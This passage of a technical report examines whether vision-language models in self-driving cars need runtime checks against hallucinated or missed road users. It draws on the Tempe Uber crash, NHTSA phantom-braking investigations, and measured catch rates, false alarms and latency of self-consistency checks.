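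The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone, which she used throughout the trip. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five, covering nearly the whole period when the software was changing its labels. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. They also criticised Uber for switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them, which removed a layer of redundancy. After the crash, Uber made those systems available again during automated driving, changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changed, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision as well as to prevent one.

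The Tempe crash is good evidence for premise 2, since a wrong entry in the object list led directly to a wrong plan. But it raises a difficulty for premise 4, because the car had an emergency function and a human supervisor, and neither prevented the crash. Uber had weakened the emergency function because it expected false alarms.

### Needless braking

The harm caused by invented objects is harder to measure. The best public record is a group of investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, into cars and trucks that braked for no apparent reason. The agency usually starts with a preliminary evaluation and may then upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall.

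One of these cases ended without a recall. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars that slowed suddenly while cruise control or a more advanced assistance function was on. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case on 29 June 2026, counts about 25,900 reports among 695,000 vehicles, after removing duplicates, and no crashes. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown, and the cars stayed in their lanes. New reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA cited a "low demonstrated hazard" but added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

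Other cases involve automatic emergency braking, which brakes harder. NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Honda's CR-V and Accord in 2024, after complaints and company records had linked inadvertent braking to 47 crashes. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* covers a separate case involving the Honda Insight and Passport. CarComplaints' *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) reproduces the agency's summary for the 2019 Volkswagen Atlas. The only death in these figures involved Daimler heavy trucks, according to The Brake Report's *NHTSA Expands Probe Into Daimler Trucks Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*.

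| Vehicles | Harm alleged in the reports | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 | No crashes | Closed in June 2026 without action by the manufacturer |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–22, and Accord, 2018–22 | 47 crashes, 93 injury incidents | Engineering analysis since 2024; Honda software update in July 2026 |
| Honda Insight, 2019–22, and Passport, 2019–23 | 3 crashes, 8 injuries | Engineering analysis since January 2025 |
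| Volkswagen Atlas, 2019 | 1 crash, 4 injury incidents | Engineering analysis since December 2024, still pending in March 2026 |
| Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks, 2017–22 | 24 crashes, 13 injuries, 1 death | Upgraded to engineering analysis |

The harm in these reports may relate to a defect, but nobody has confirmed the cause in each case. Honda has suggested that some customers did not understand the limits of the system. A jury also found for the company in a lawsuit by CR-V and Accord owners, according to Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda*. Yet Honda's *Product Update* (2026), a bulletin to dealers dated 24 July, attributes possible unexpected deceleration in some of these cars to "software programming issues". Honda says in another bulletin for the same model years that new software is meant to improve the driver's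 experience.

Not every needless stop involves an invented object. A system may also brake because it misjudged the position of a real one, such as a car in the next lane or a bridge overhead. The complaints describe what the driver saw and felt, which is seldom enough to tell these two errors apart.

NHTSA investigated vehicles from Cruise, General Motors' former self-driving subsidiary, for braking too hard and for stopping and not moving again. GM Authority's *NHTSA Closes Investigation Regarding Cruise AV Hard Braking Issues* (2024) reports that the agency closed the case after collecting information from Cruise and five other operators. The agency found that the risk from an immobilised vehicle depends heavily on where it stands and how easily others can see it. A fallback that stops the car is therefore not always safe, especially just past a bend or on a railway crossing.

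None of the systems in Tempe or these braking cases used a language model to perceive the road. Public summaries of this kind mostly describe what a vehicle did and include little about its software, so a language model's part in a crash could easily go unrecorded. For now, premise 2 rests on an analogy. The analogy is sound for the mechanism, because a planner that relies on an object list responds to a wrong entry the same way whichever model produced it. However, the cases provide no estimate of how often a language model's errors would cause harm.

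### What testing can exclude

The follow-up paper bases premise 3 on the observation that VLMs are not deterministic, so the same image can produce different answers, but its own figures suggest that this matters less than it might seem. When Mahawatta Dona and colleagues ran their checking experiment twice on the same 1,000 images, they counted 310 hallucinated responses in the first run and 316 in the second. A test can therefore estimate the overall error rate quite consistently. It can't be used to predict which image on tomorrow's drive will produce an error, even if engineers fixed the settings so that the same image always gave the same answer, because each new camera image is slightly different.

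Coverage is a more serious problem. The 1,000 images came from one city and showed daytime scenes without bad weather, and the models could name only seven kinds of object. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues acknowledge these limits and leave unfamiliar objects and situations to future work. But developers put a language model in the car mainly to handle unfamiliar situations, so tests are weakest where developers most want the model's help. Showing that a serious error is very rare also takes an enormous number of scenes, even where images are easy to find.

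As worded, though, premise 3 is too easy to satisfy. No test excludes every fault in brakes or tyres either, but nobody concludes from this that each tyre needs a backup. The argument needs the stronger premise that testing cannot show the model's remaining error rate to be low enough for its job. Whether this is true depends on the job. A developer might be able to test an adviser well enough if it only suggests when to change lanes and a separate system handles emergencies. For a VLA that outputs the path itself, the acceptable rate of serious errors is far lower, so the tests would have to be much larger.

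Under the follow-up paper's approach, a runtime safeguard adds to design-time testing because the checker must be tested too. If the checker is itself a language model, it can also hallucinate, and a third model added to check it would have the same problem. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues therefore want engineers to qualify the checker against ground truth before it goes into a vehicle, just like the captioner.

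### If other sensors already cover the miss

One objection to premise 2 is that a VLM's failure to mention a pedestrian may not affect the car. If a describer such as Waymo's leaves out a pedestrian, other components can still place her on the planner's map, with a distance and speed that the VLM could not have supplied. Automatic emergency braking may also protect her. Checking the VLM's description would then use computing power to find a pedestrian whom the car did not rely on the VLM to detect.

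The objection seems right for ordinary road users and a describer of this kind. It fails for a VLA whose path comes straight from the model, unless something else checks that path. It is also weak in the cases that developers add a language model to handle, such as the burning vehicle beside a clear lane or the traffic lights carried as cargo. If only the VLM can recognise the danger, the other sensors do not compensate for its mistakes.

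Redundant sensors protect people only if the system uses their measurements to control the vehicle. In the Tempe crash, radar and lidar both detected the pedestrian in the dark several seconds before impact. Their measurements did not help because the software misclassified her and discarded her tracking history, and because Uber had disabled the Volvo's independent braking.

The Tesla case weakly supports the same conclusion. NHTSA noted that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data aligned with the company's change in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. This is what one would expect if radar had been helping to rule out obstacles that the cameras falsely detected. It does not prove that removing radar caused the needless braking, and Tesla later reduced the problem with software updates.

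If lidar is the reason a VLM's omission does no harm, then lidar is acting as a runtime safeguard, and engineers have to show that it works in that role. Anyone who raises this objection then accepts that a safeguard is necessary and disagrees only about which one to use.

### If newer models err less

Premise 1 relies on evidence from old models, and error rates have been falling. GPT-4.5-preview missed a quarter fewer objects than GPT-4o on the same images, and Alpamayo 1.5 hallucinated far less than ORION in scenes with pedestrians. A safeguard designed around LLaVA's errors, such as reporting parking meters that weren't there, could be obsolete before it reaches a production car.

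Improving the models is not enough on its own, because a car uses its perception so often. Suppose a model describes the scene once a second and makes a serious error in one description out of 10,000. That error rate would be extraordinarily low by the standards of the published tests, yet it amounts to one serious error about every three hours of driving. Many such errors would last for a single frame and do no damage. Errors that persist, perhaps because the same confusing reflection stays in view, are more dangerous, and an average rate does not show how common they are. The model in the car may also be less accurate than the best one available, since it has to be small enough to run there.

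The second part of the objection is harder to answer. As errors become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of any check's flags. If one description in 10,000 is wrong, a check that catches 75 per cent of wrong descriptions and flags 10 per cent of correct ones raises roughly 1,300 false alarms for each error it catches. If a developer installs a better captioner but keeps the old checker, the checker may interrupt the car constantly, almost always without reason. Better models therefore weaken premise 1 and make premise 4 harder to meet. The check has to improve along with the model, mainly by raising fewer false alarms.

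### Using the model only in training

Most of the argument for runtime safeguards does not apply if a developer keeps the language model out of the vehicle. The model can instead process recorded drives in a data centre, where it can search for rare scenes, propose labels for human reviewers or train a smaller model. The car then runs only the resulting software. Aurora does this on a small scale, using a VLM to help size the boxes for its 3D labels.

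Using the model offline to label training data removes several difficulties. It can take six seconds to answer because no car is travelling at 50 km/h while it waits for the result. Reviewers can check the output against lidar, later frames in which a hidden cyclist comes into view, or their own judgement. If they disagree about an image, they can discard it, while a car on the road would still have to handle the junction ahead. An occasional invented pedestrian is one bad label among many thousands of good ones, and often does little harm to training.

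If the language model makes a systematic error, such as regularly overlooking people in wheelchairs, the detector trained on its labels may learn the same error and repeat it in every car in the fleet. Human reviewers may not notice, particularly if their job is to approve the labels on the screen and not to look for missing ones. Because the cars don't carry the language model, a check designed for language-model output would have nothing to inspect.

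This approach also loses capability. A conventional detector trained in this way can recognise more kinds of object than before, but the list of kinds is still fixed when the car leaves the factory. It will not recognise the traffic light on the truck as cargo unless its training included something similar. Developers who want this kind of judgement while the car is driving have to run a model capable of it, even if only a small student model.

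Even so, *BetterCheck*'s own evidence supports this alternative better than it supports calling safeguards "unavoidable". Mahawatta Dona and colleagues state that current VLMs are too demanding for driver assistance or automated driving, because they either need too much computing power in the car or take too long to reach through a cloud service. They expect later generations to improve. Some truck developers already report running a VLM on board, so the limitation is not universal. Where it does apply, a safeguard is unavoidable only if someone has already decided to put the model in the vehicle.

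### Conventional detectors err too

Every documented case above came from conventional perception software. The Gothenburg experiments did not include a detector for comparison, so they cannot show that VLMs are worse. If premises 1 to 3 justify a runtime safeguard for language models, they seem to justify one for every perception system, and a critic could fairly ask why language models should be singled out.

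The conclusion that runtime safeguards are necessary also applies to detectors, and engineers already act on it. They discard detections with low scores, require an object to persist over several frames, compare camera data with radar, and keep emergency braking separate from the rest of the system. These are runtime safeguards, although people in the industry may think of them as parts of the pipeline. The NTSB criticized Uber partly for removing such a safeguard from a system the company knew was immature.

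The usual safeguards are harder to apply to language models than to detectors, whose mistakes come in a form that other software can test. An answer such as "There are people" has no score to compare with a threshold and no position to compare with a radar echo. Tracking an object over time requires some way to tell that "a man near a van" in one answer and "a pedestrian" in the next are the same person. The defensible claim is therefore that a language model that takes over part of a detector's job should face checks at least as strict as the detector did. Someone has to build those checks because they do not come with the model. This claim doesn't require VLMs to make more mistakes than detectors, and evidence that they do is missing.

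### When the safeguard is a hazard

The remaining objection is to premise 4. A runtime check also affects the car, and a bad one can make driving more dangerous than having no check.

Automatic emergency braking is itself a runtime safeguard. It monitors for driver errors and brakes when it computes that a collision is near. In the Honda, Volkswagen and Daimler cases, the alleged harm came from its false alarms. These cases show that false alarms harm people, and the Daimler reports include a death. Such braking may still be a good idea overall. Honda maintains that its system helps to reduce rear-end collisions, and complaint counts leave out the crashes that never happened.

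False alarms also do harm through the way people respond to them. Uber's engineers expected too many, so they delayed braking. Drivers may switch a function off or stop reacting to its warnings. But when a check rarely raises an alarm, a supervisor may conclude that there is no need to look. The NTSB described the Tempe operator's long glances away from the road as a typical effect of automation complacency.

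A runtime check may also fail to act when it should. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns an estimated 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving software. The alleged defect was that the software's degradation detection, which monitors whether the system can still see well enough, failed to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA closed this preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026, but that does not by itself clear the system, because the agency also closes a preliminary evaluation when it moves a case to the next stage. Whatever the outcome, the allegation is relevant because it concerns a check already in use on the road.

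Supporters of safeguards can answer that braking fully on every flag would be reckless, but a car could respond more gently by easing off the accelerator, keeping a larger gap or postponing an overtaking manoeuvre. The Tesla investigation gives this answer some support, because thousands of unexplained slowdowns led to no recorded crash. However, those cars had drivers who could override a slowdown within seconds, and an empty robotaxi has no driver. A gentle response is also less likely than full braking to prevent a collision with someone the model really has missed.

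The self-check in *BetterCheck* removes sentences that the model's other captions do not support. At the measured error rate, about four of every 1,000 sentences from GPT-4o are wrong. The check would remove one or two of those four, along with about 85 correct sentences. If one of the 85 was "There are people", removing it would create a missed object. LLaVA made many more mistakes, about 144 per 1,000 sentences, and the check would remove about 36 of them along with 96 correct sentences. Removing sentences also cannot restore a pedestrian whom the caption left out, and Mahawatta Dona and colleagues regard missed objects as more dangerous than invented ones.

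They nevertheless conclude that models can improve their captions by checking them. The Matthews correlation coefficients in the same paper are less favourable. This coefficient measures how well a check's verdicts agree with the truth, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and it was 0.08 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for LLaVA. In the follow-up, the check's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of wrong responses it flagged and the share of correct ones it passed) was 53 per cent, compared with 50 for chance. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues describe the method as applicable in principle, but acknowledge that it mislabels many responses and is too slow for time-critical control.

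These results count against two versions of one method, tested with models that are now old. A check might still meet premise 4 by comparing successive frames, using lidar or limiting what the planner may do with the model's output. Meeting it would be hard in any case, because a check that ran once a second and flagged only 1 per cent of correct descriptions would raise 36 false alarms an hour. NHTSA opened its Tesla investigation after 314 complaints, although most owners in the fleet never reported a problem.

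## Asking a language model to check a description

The easiest check to build needs no extra sensor. Software prompts the model to describe the same image several times, and a language model judges whether the descriptions agree. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) proposed this method for text and tested it on short biographies that GPT-3 had written. If a model has learned the facts of someone's life, it should give much the same facts each time, but details it makes up should vary, so disagreement is a warning sign. The method needs neither ground truth nor access to the model's inner workings, so a carmaker can use it even with a model available only through a cloud service.

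*A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that matching captions word for word is infeasible because different wordings can describe the same scene equally well. A language model can recognise when two wordings mean the same thing, but it can also get this wrong.

### How the automotive version works

In their 2024 self-checking study, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues adapted SelfCheckGPT to street images. The procedure has five steps:

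1. The captioner describes the image five times, with the same prompt each time.
2. Software splits the first caption into sentences.
3. The checker receives one of these sentences and one of the other four captions, and answers yes or no to the question "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" It repeats this for every sentence and every other caption.
4. Software calculates each sentence's support, which is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of other captions.
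5. Software deletes sentences with too little support. It then averages the support of the sentences that remain and flags the caption if the average is too low.

The cut-off for a sentence was 50 per cent, which the paper describes as arbitrary. The checker never receives the image, so it can test only whether the captions agree with one another.

Suppose a delivery van has stopped beside some parked cars, and a pedestrian is stepping out from behind it. There is no cyclist. The captioner writes five captions in the required format ("There are cars. There is a van."), which mention the following:

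| Caption | Cars | Van | Cyclists | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Caption 1 invents a cyclist and misses the pedestrian. Its three sentences get these scores:

- "There are cars": 4 of 4 other captions, or 100 per cent
- "There is a van": 3 of 4, or 75 per cent
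- "There are cyclists": 1 of 4, or 25 per cent

The software correctly deletes the cyclists. The other two sentences have an average support of 87.5 per cent, so the caption passes. It now lists cars and a van. It still omits the pedestrian, who appears in all four of the other captions, because the procedure tests only sentences from caption 1 and none of them is about pedestrians.

### Finding what a caption leaves out

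In *BetterCheck*, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues changed this step by generating three captions per image and testing every sentence in each caption against the other two. Applied to the five captions above, this method would test "There are people" from caption 2. Captions 3, 4 and 5 support it and caption 1 does not, so its support is 75 per cent. The software would keep the sentence and could add it to the final description.

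This works only if most of the captions mention her. If only caption 2 did, the other captions would not support its sentence, and the software would delete the only correct report of a person in the road. A half-hidden pedestrian is the kind of object that a model might mention in only one caption out of five. When captions disagree, the check cannot determine whether one caption includes an invented object or the others missed a real one.

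Omissions that all the captions share go undetected. The 2024 paper illustrates this with a sequence of eight images, each showing a pedestrian. For one image, both captions shown are "There is a tree". They agree and contain no invented road user, but they omit the pedestrian.

In *Towards Systematic Qualification*, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues had the checker compare whole responses because the captioner produced lists of objects instead of sentences. The checker judged whether each of four further lists supported the first one, and the software flagged the first list unless its average support was above 50 per cent. Comparing whole lists can reveal an omission if the checker treats any difference as a disagreement. But a checker that takes the question literally will pass the list "car, truck" when another list reads "car, truck, pedestrian", because the longer list supports the shorter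 one. To catch such an omission, the software would also have to ask whether the first list supports the others.

Lists cause another difficulty because each object has its own entry. If one response is "car, car, car, pedestrian" and the next has only two cars, the second does not fully support the first. Small differences in counting can make a useful description fail the check.

### Catch rates and false alarms

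The table below shows the three studies' results, converted to the catch rate and false-alarm rate used throughout this report. The 2024 study checked captions, the 2025 study checked sentences and the 2026 study checked whole lists, so the rows are not directly comparable. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Captioner and checker | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Share of outputs flagged | Share of all outputs that are wrong | Share of flagged outputs that are wrong |
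|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: LLaVA, checked by GPT-4o | 29.9% | 19.9% | 21.3% | 13.9% | 19.5% |
| 2024: GPT-4o, checked by itself | 8.5% | 6.0% | 6.1% | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| 2024: LLaVA, checked by Llama3 | 0% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 13.6% | 0% |
| 2025: GPT-4o, checked by itself | 40.9% | 8.6% | 8.7% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| 2025: LLaVA, checked by itself | 25.1% | 11.2% | 13.2% | 14.4% | 27.4% |
| 2026: LLaVA, checked by GPT-4o | 98.4% | 91.7% | 93.8% | 31.0% | 32.5% |

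In 2024 a wrong caption was one with an invented road user. Omissions gave different results, described below.

A program that flagged outputs at random would have equal catch and false-alarm rates, and the last two columns would also be equal. By that standard, the 98.4 per cent catch rate from 2026 is one of the weakest results in the table. The check flagged 938 of 1,000 responses and caught 305 of the 310 wrong ones. Flagging 938 at random would have caught about 291. A second run gave nearly the same result, so the advantage over chance is probably real, but it is very small.

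Of the checks in *BetterCheck*, GPT-4o's check of its own sentences did best compared with chance. It flagged 40.91 per cent of the wrong sentences, almost five times the rate at which it flagged correct ones. But only about one flag in fifty was right, because so few sentences were wrong. The 40.91 per cent is also uncertain, since it could be 9 of 22 or 18 of 44 and so may be based on a few dozen wrong sentences at most.

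Precision hides all of this when most outputs are already correct. In an extreme case from 2024, Llama3 checked GPT-4o's captions with a precision of 96.4 per cent, a recall of 99.7 per cent and an F1 score of 98 per cent, the highest F1 score for invented road users in the study's main comparison. It caught none of the wrong captions, and a program that passed every caption would have scored about as well.

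SelfCheckGPT was first tested on biographies in which about 73 per cent of the sentences were wrong, so even flagging sentences at random would usually have been right. Success on such text is a poor guide to how well a check will work when only one sentence in 250 is wrong.

Llama3's failure also matters because its pairing with LLaVA could run without a cloud connection, which particularly interested Mahawatta Dona and colleagues. Of the pairings they tested on LLaVA's captions, this one would be easier to put in a car, but it caught no errors.

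### Figures that don't fit together

The table leaves out MiniCPM-V because of the probable copying error in its *BetterCheck* figures.

The 2026 study has a more serious problem, the unexplained gap between its 690 "correct" responses from LLaVA and the roughly 78 that matched the ground truth exactly. The check passed only 62 responses. If "correct" had meant an exact match, anywhere from none to all of those 62 might have been correct, so the false-alarm rate could have been between 21 and 100 per cent. The catch rate would have been at least 93 per cent regardless, because the check flagged nearly every response.

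The 2024 study's figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports that 76.4 per cent of LLaVA's captions had no invented road user before checking, but its precision, recall and specificity for GPT-4o's check can all be right only if that share was about 86 per cent. The check's precision was 87.6 per cent, an improvement of less than two points on the implied share, compared with 11 on the reported one.

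### Results at night

The 2024 study also divides its Waymo results by time of day and concludes that the method works best in daylight. For LLaVA's captions with GPT-4o as the checker, the false-alarm rate supports this conclusion, rising from 11.7 per cent by day to 17.9 per cent at dawn and dusk and 22.5 per cent at night. However, the catch rate improved in both darker conditions, from 26.1 per cent by day to about 39 per cent.

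The night-time figures are for 160 captions, of which 18 contained an invented road user. The check caught 7 of these and flagged 32 correct captions. GPT-4o's own night-time captions contained no invented road users, but its check still flagged 12.4 per cent of them, compared with 3.6 per cent of its correct daytime captions, possibly because a dark image leads a model to mention different objects each time, even when all of them are there. A car that slowed down at each flag would do so most often at night, usually because of a false alarm.

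### The filter removes real road users

The 2024 study tested separately whether the check could find captions that left out a kind of road user, and found that it could not. GPT-4o flagged 19.6 per cent of LLaVA's incomplete captions and 21.9 per cent of its complete ones. For GPT-4o's own captions, the rates were 5.9 and 6.2 per cent. Llama3 flagged about 0.5 per cent of the incomplete captions from either model.

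These figures are for the original captions. The results look much better after the software deleted poorly supported sentences. The catch rate for LLaVA's incomplete captions nearly doubled to 38.3 per cent, the false-alarm rate fell to 12.2 per cent, and the Matthews correlation coefficient rose from −0.02 to 0.30. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues conclude that the method with sentence filtering improved overall performance only marginally.

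The improvement has an unwelcome explanation. The published rates make it possible to calculate how many captions contained each type of error before and after filtering. With GPT-4o as the checker, the results are:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's captions with an invented road user | 13.9% | 6.5% |
| LLaVA's captions with a missed road user | 26.8% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o's captions with an invented road user | 3.6% | 3.0% |
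| GPT-4o's captions with a missed road user | 27.2% | 30.1% |

The starting values differ somewhat from the error rates the paper reports directly, but the direction of the change is clear. Filtering roughly halved the number of LLaVA captions with invented road users, and it also turned about 8 in every 100 captions from complete to incomplete. The share of flagged captions did not change. The check seemed to get better at finding omissions because the filter had created new ones in captions that the check was already flagging.

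The trade-off was worse for GPT-4o, with about four captions losing a real road user for every one that lost its invented road users. Because missing a road user is usually more dangerous than inventing one, a filter with these results should not delete anything from a description that a planner relies on. Software could instead keep the doubtful sentence and mark it as uncertain. The planner could then allow for a cyclist who may not exist, though it would sometimes be more cautious than necessary.

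### When every sample contains the same error

SelfCheckGPT relies on made-up content changing from one answer to the next. This is plausible for an invented date of birth, since a model could produce many different dates. An invented object in a street scene may change less. The captioner receives the same image each time, so if a row of parked cars leads LLaVA to add parking meters to one caption, LLaVA may well add them to every caption.

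In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this problem with text questions about science and general knowledge. When a model answered wrongly, they drew 15 more answers to the same question and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. They then tested several detectors separately on these errors and on errors where the answers varied.

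Semantic entropy, a detector closely related to SelfCheckGPT, groups sampled answers by meaning and treats a wide spread as a sign of error. Tan and colleagues measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Across four models and two sets of questions, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

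Larger models do not solve this problem. In the Qwen and Llama families, errors that varied between answers became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If the same is true of street scenes, a larger captioning model would make fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of them would pass a consistency check. The study did not include vision models, so this is uncertain, but the possibility is a reason to measure self-consistent errors separately before relying on such a check.

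Changing the question can expose some errors that a model repeats when asked again. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal question that ChatGPT answered wrongly. ChatGPT mostly repeated the error when asked again, and SelfCheckGPT gave the answer a hallucination score of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's method, MetaQA, has the model rewrite its answer as several statements with the same meaning and several with the opposite meaning, then asks it whether each one is true. If the answer is correct, the first group should be true and the second false. MetaQA gave the wrong legal answer a score of 1.0. With the model Mistral-7B, MetaQA had an average F1 score of 0.435, compared with 0.205 for SelfCheckGPT.

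In a vehicle, this would mean asking about both "A cyclist is passing the van" and "No cyclist is passing the van". Models may not be able to handle the negated statement, since most of the models Gangisetty and colleagues tested did badly on negated questions. *BetterCheck* also warns that this method could introduce double negatives, which could make the check unreliable.

### Using a different model

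A different model may not make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They trained a small classifier on the second model's internal signals as it processed the first model's answer, then combined its score with that of a similar classifier for the first model. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, this raised the detection score from 0.825 to 0.879 with a large Llama model and to 0.845 with a three-billion-parameter one. The improvement with the small model is encouraging for cars, which have limited computing power, but the classifiers need labelled examples of right and wrong answers for training.

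*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) also found that a second model can help even when it is weaker than the one it checks. To save computing time, its method starts with self-consistency and runs the second model only if the result falls in a middle range. Skipping the second model could be dangerous in a car. If the captioner invents the same cyclist in every caption, the first stage finds strong agreement, so the method never runs the second model, which might not have reported a cyclist.

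When GPT-4o checked LLaVA in the Gothenburg studies, it compared LLaVA's captions only with each other, so it had no independent information about the street. A related method, CrossCheckGPT, compares a model's answer with other models' answers to the same prompt. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues cite it as a basis for their adaptation and note that its test on 1,143 image-captioning records did not focus on traffic.

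In the example above, a second captioner could mention the pedestrian even if the first left her out of all five captions. The software would have no way to tell which description was right, but the conflict would be a reason to slow down. Both models would still use the same camera, so glare that hides her from one may hide her from the other.

### Checkers that use the image

Some recent methods check each object name against the image while the model is generating its description. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) argues that a model's confidence in its next word shows how plausible the word is, not how well the image supports it. Its method adds a small verifier that examines each object as the model names it. If the risk that the object is invented is high, the software goes back to just before the name, blocks the object and its synonyms, and has the model continue.

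At one setting, this reduced a standard measure of invented objects by 43.6 per cent on a general image benchmark and kept 99.6 per cent of the real objects the model had named. On a second benchmark, the share of named objects that were invented fell by 37 per cent. Neither benchmark used traffic scenes, so these figures cannot be compared directly with those for the Gothenburg filter. They suggest that a check can remove invented objects while deleting far fewer real ones, if it has access to the image.

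*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) masks visual content and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes. If "cyclist" remains just as likely with that content hidden, the word probably came from language patterns. A small neural network combines this change with measurements of how the model's attention shifts between image and text, and outputs a hallucination score.

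Both methods need access to the model's internal workings, which a carmaker has with an open model but usually not with one in the cloud. They also test only objects that the model has named, so they cannot catch a pedestrian it fails to mention.

### Errors by the checker

Models used as checkers can hallucinate too, and those in the Gothenburg studies seem to have been strongly biased towards one answer. Llama3 passed nearly 99 per cent of LLaVA's captions, including all the wrong ones. GPT-4o flagged 21 per cent of LLaVA's captions in 2024 but 94 per cent of its lists in 2026. Both studies used the same version of LLaVA, but the images, prompts and format had changed.

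It is unclear how much of this is due to the checker, because the published rates compare only the final verdict with the ground truth and so combine two kinds of failure. The checker is wrong if it answers "yes" when the captions disagree. But if five captions all mention the same invented cyclist, the method fails even though the checker correctly answers "yes" each time.

Engineers could separate them by testing the checker on pairs of captions that people have already judged. The test set should include the cases that cause trouble on the road: "people" versus "pedestrian", three cars versus two, and a short list versus a longer one. A checker that failed this test would need a new prompt or a replacement, and generating more captions would not help.

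### How long a check takes

The six-second average from the 2026 study is for a single response, and a self-check needs many. The list version uses five responses from the captioner and four from the checker. Run one after another at six seconds each, these take 54 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 750 metres. If all the captions run in parallel, followed by all the checks in parallel, the process takes 12 seconds and the vehicle travels about 167 metres.

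Checking every sentence is more demanding. The sample caption by GPT-4o in *BetterCheck* has eight sentences. With three captions of that length, comparing each sentence with the other two captions takes 48 comparisons. A yes-or-no answer should take less time than a caption, so each comparison probably takes less than six seconds, but the number of calls grows with the number of objects, so a busy junction would take longest to check.

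Current driving models can be far faster, depending mainly on whether they generate text. *AutoMoT* (2026) compares several vision-language-action models. *AUGUstus* (2026), by Ye, Jiang and colleagues, mostly at Peking University or the Chinese carmaker XPeng, reports times for a model run in a real car. The hardware differs, so the table shows only the general range.

| Model and mode | Time per output | Distance at 50 km/h |
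|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT, with reasoning updated separately | 0.037 s | 0.5 m |
| AUGUstus, path only, in the car | 0.083 s | 1.2 m |
| SimLingo | 0.43 s | 6 m |
| AutoVLA, fast mode | 1.1 s | 15 m |
| AUGUstus, explanation of 166 tokens (words or parts of words) | about 4.5 s | about 63 m |
| OpenEMMA | 7.7 s | 107 m |
| AutoVLA, slow mode | 10.5 s | 146 m |

Generating text is slow because a model produces it one token at a time. *FlashDrive* (2026) identifies this step as the largest single part of the delay in the driving model it speeds up, at about 170 of 356 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, even after some optimisation. A faster method of generating text reduced that part considerably, and all the changes together made the model four times as fast on Jetson Thor, a computer small enough for a vehicle. The improvement was nearly tenfold when the model produced six possible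 paths instead of one. Generating several captions of one image might bring a similar benefit, since the captions would also share the work of processing the image, but the study did not test this.

Developers can also save time by not generating the text. Ye and colleagues train AUGUstus to output a path first and then a description of where other road users are and where they will go. In the car, they switch the description off, and the model produces 12 paths a second. A check that compares captions can't run on such a system unless the text is switched back on, which would bring back the delay.

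Laboratory tests may also understate how long models take on a vehicle. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) timed five driving models on a vehicle, with 200 calls to each model under each of three conditions. Even with nothing else running, three of the five were more than 10 per cent slower than in the laboratory on the same type of graphics card. With the cameras, localisation, logging and display tools running, three missed the 1.2-second deadline, mostly because of the display tools. After the researchers closed those tools, three models met the deadline, one missed it by 7 milliseconds, and Alpamayo 1.5 also missed it. Two of the three that met the deadline missed it when the measurement included the full end-to-end delay.

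If display tools can make a driving model miss its deadline, a second language model that checks the driving model's output on the same processor could do so too. To avoid this delay, a developer could give the checker its own processor, at extra cost, or run it on only some of the images.

A slow check might still suit a model used as an adviser. If a burning vehicle is blocking the road and the car has already stopped, waiting 12 seconds to confirm the scene before turning round does little harm. But if a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 30 metres ahead, a car travelling at 50 km/h would reach her in about two seconds, too soon for any of the self-checks in the Gothenburg studies to finish.

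## Votes, successive frames and confidence scores

When a model answers only yes or no, software can compare its answers by counting them, without a second language model to judge whether two descriptions agree. In their 2024 pedestrian study, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues asked GPT-4V and LLaVA three times whether each of 1,868 image regions cut from street scenes contained a pedestrian. They took the majority answer, a rule called best-of-three. They also tested rules that use earlier frames of the same video, but they did not test checking the model's confidence in each answer. A car with a single camera could run any of these checks.

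### Best of three

A majority vote strengthens whichever answer a model already tends to give. Let p be the chance that the model answers "yes" when a pedestrian is there. If the three answers are independent, the chance of finding her is:

- with a majority of three: 3p² − 2p³
- with at least one "yes" in three: 1 − (1 − p)³

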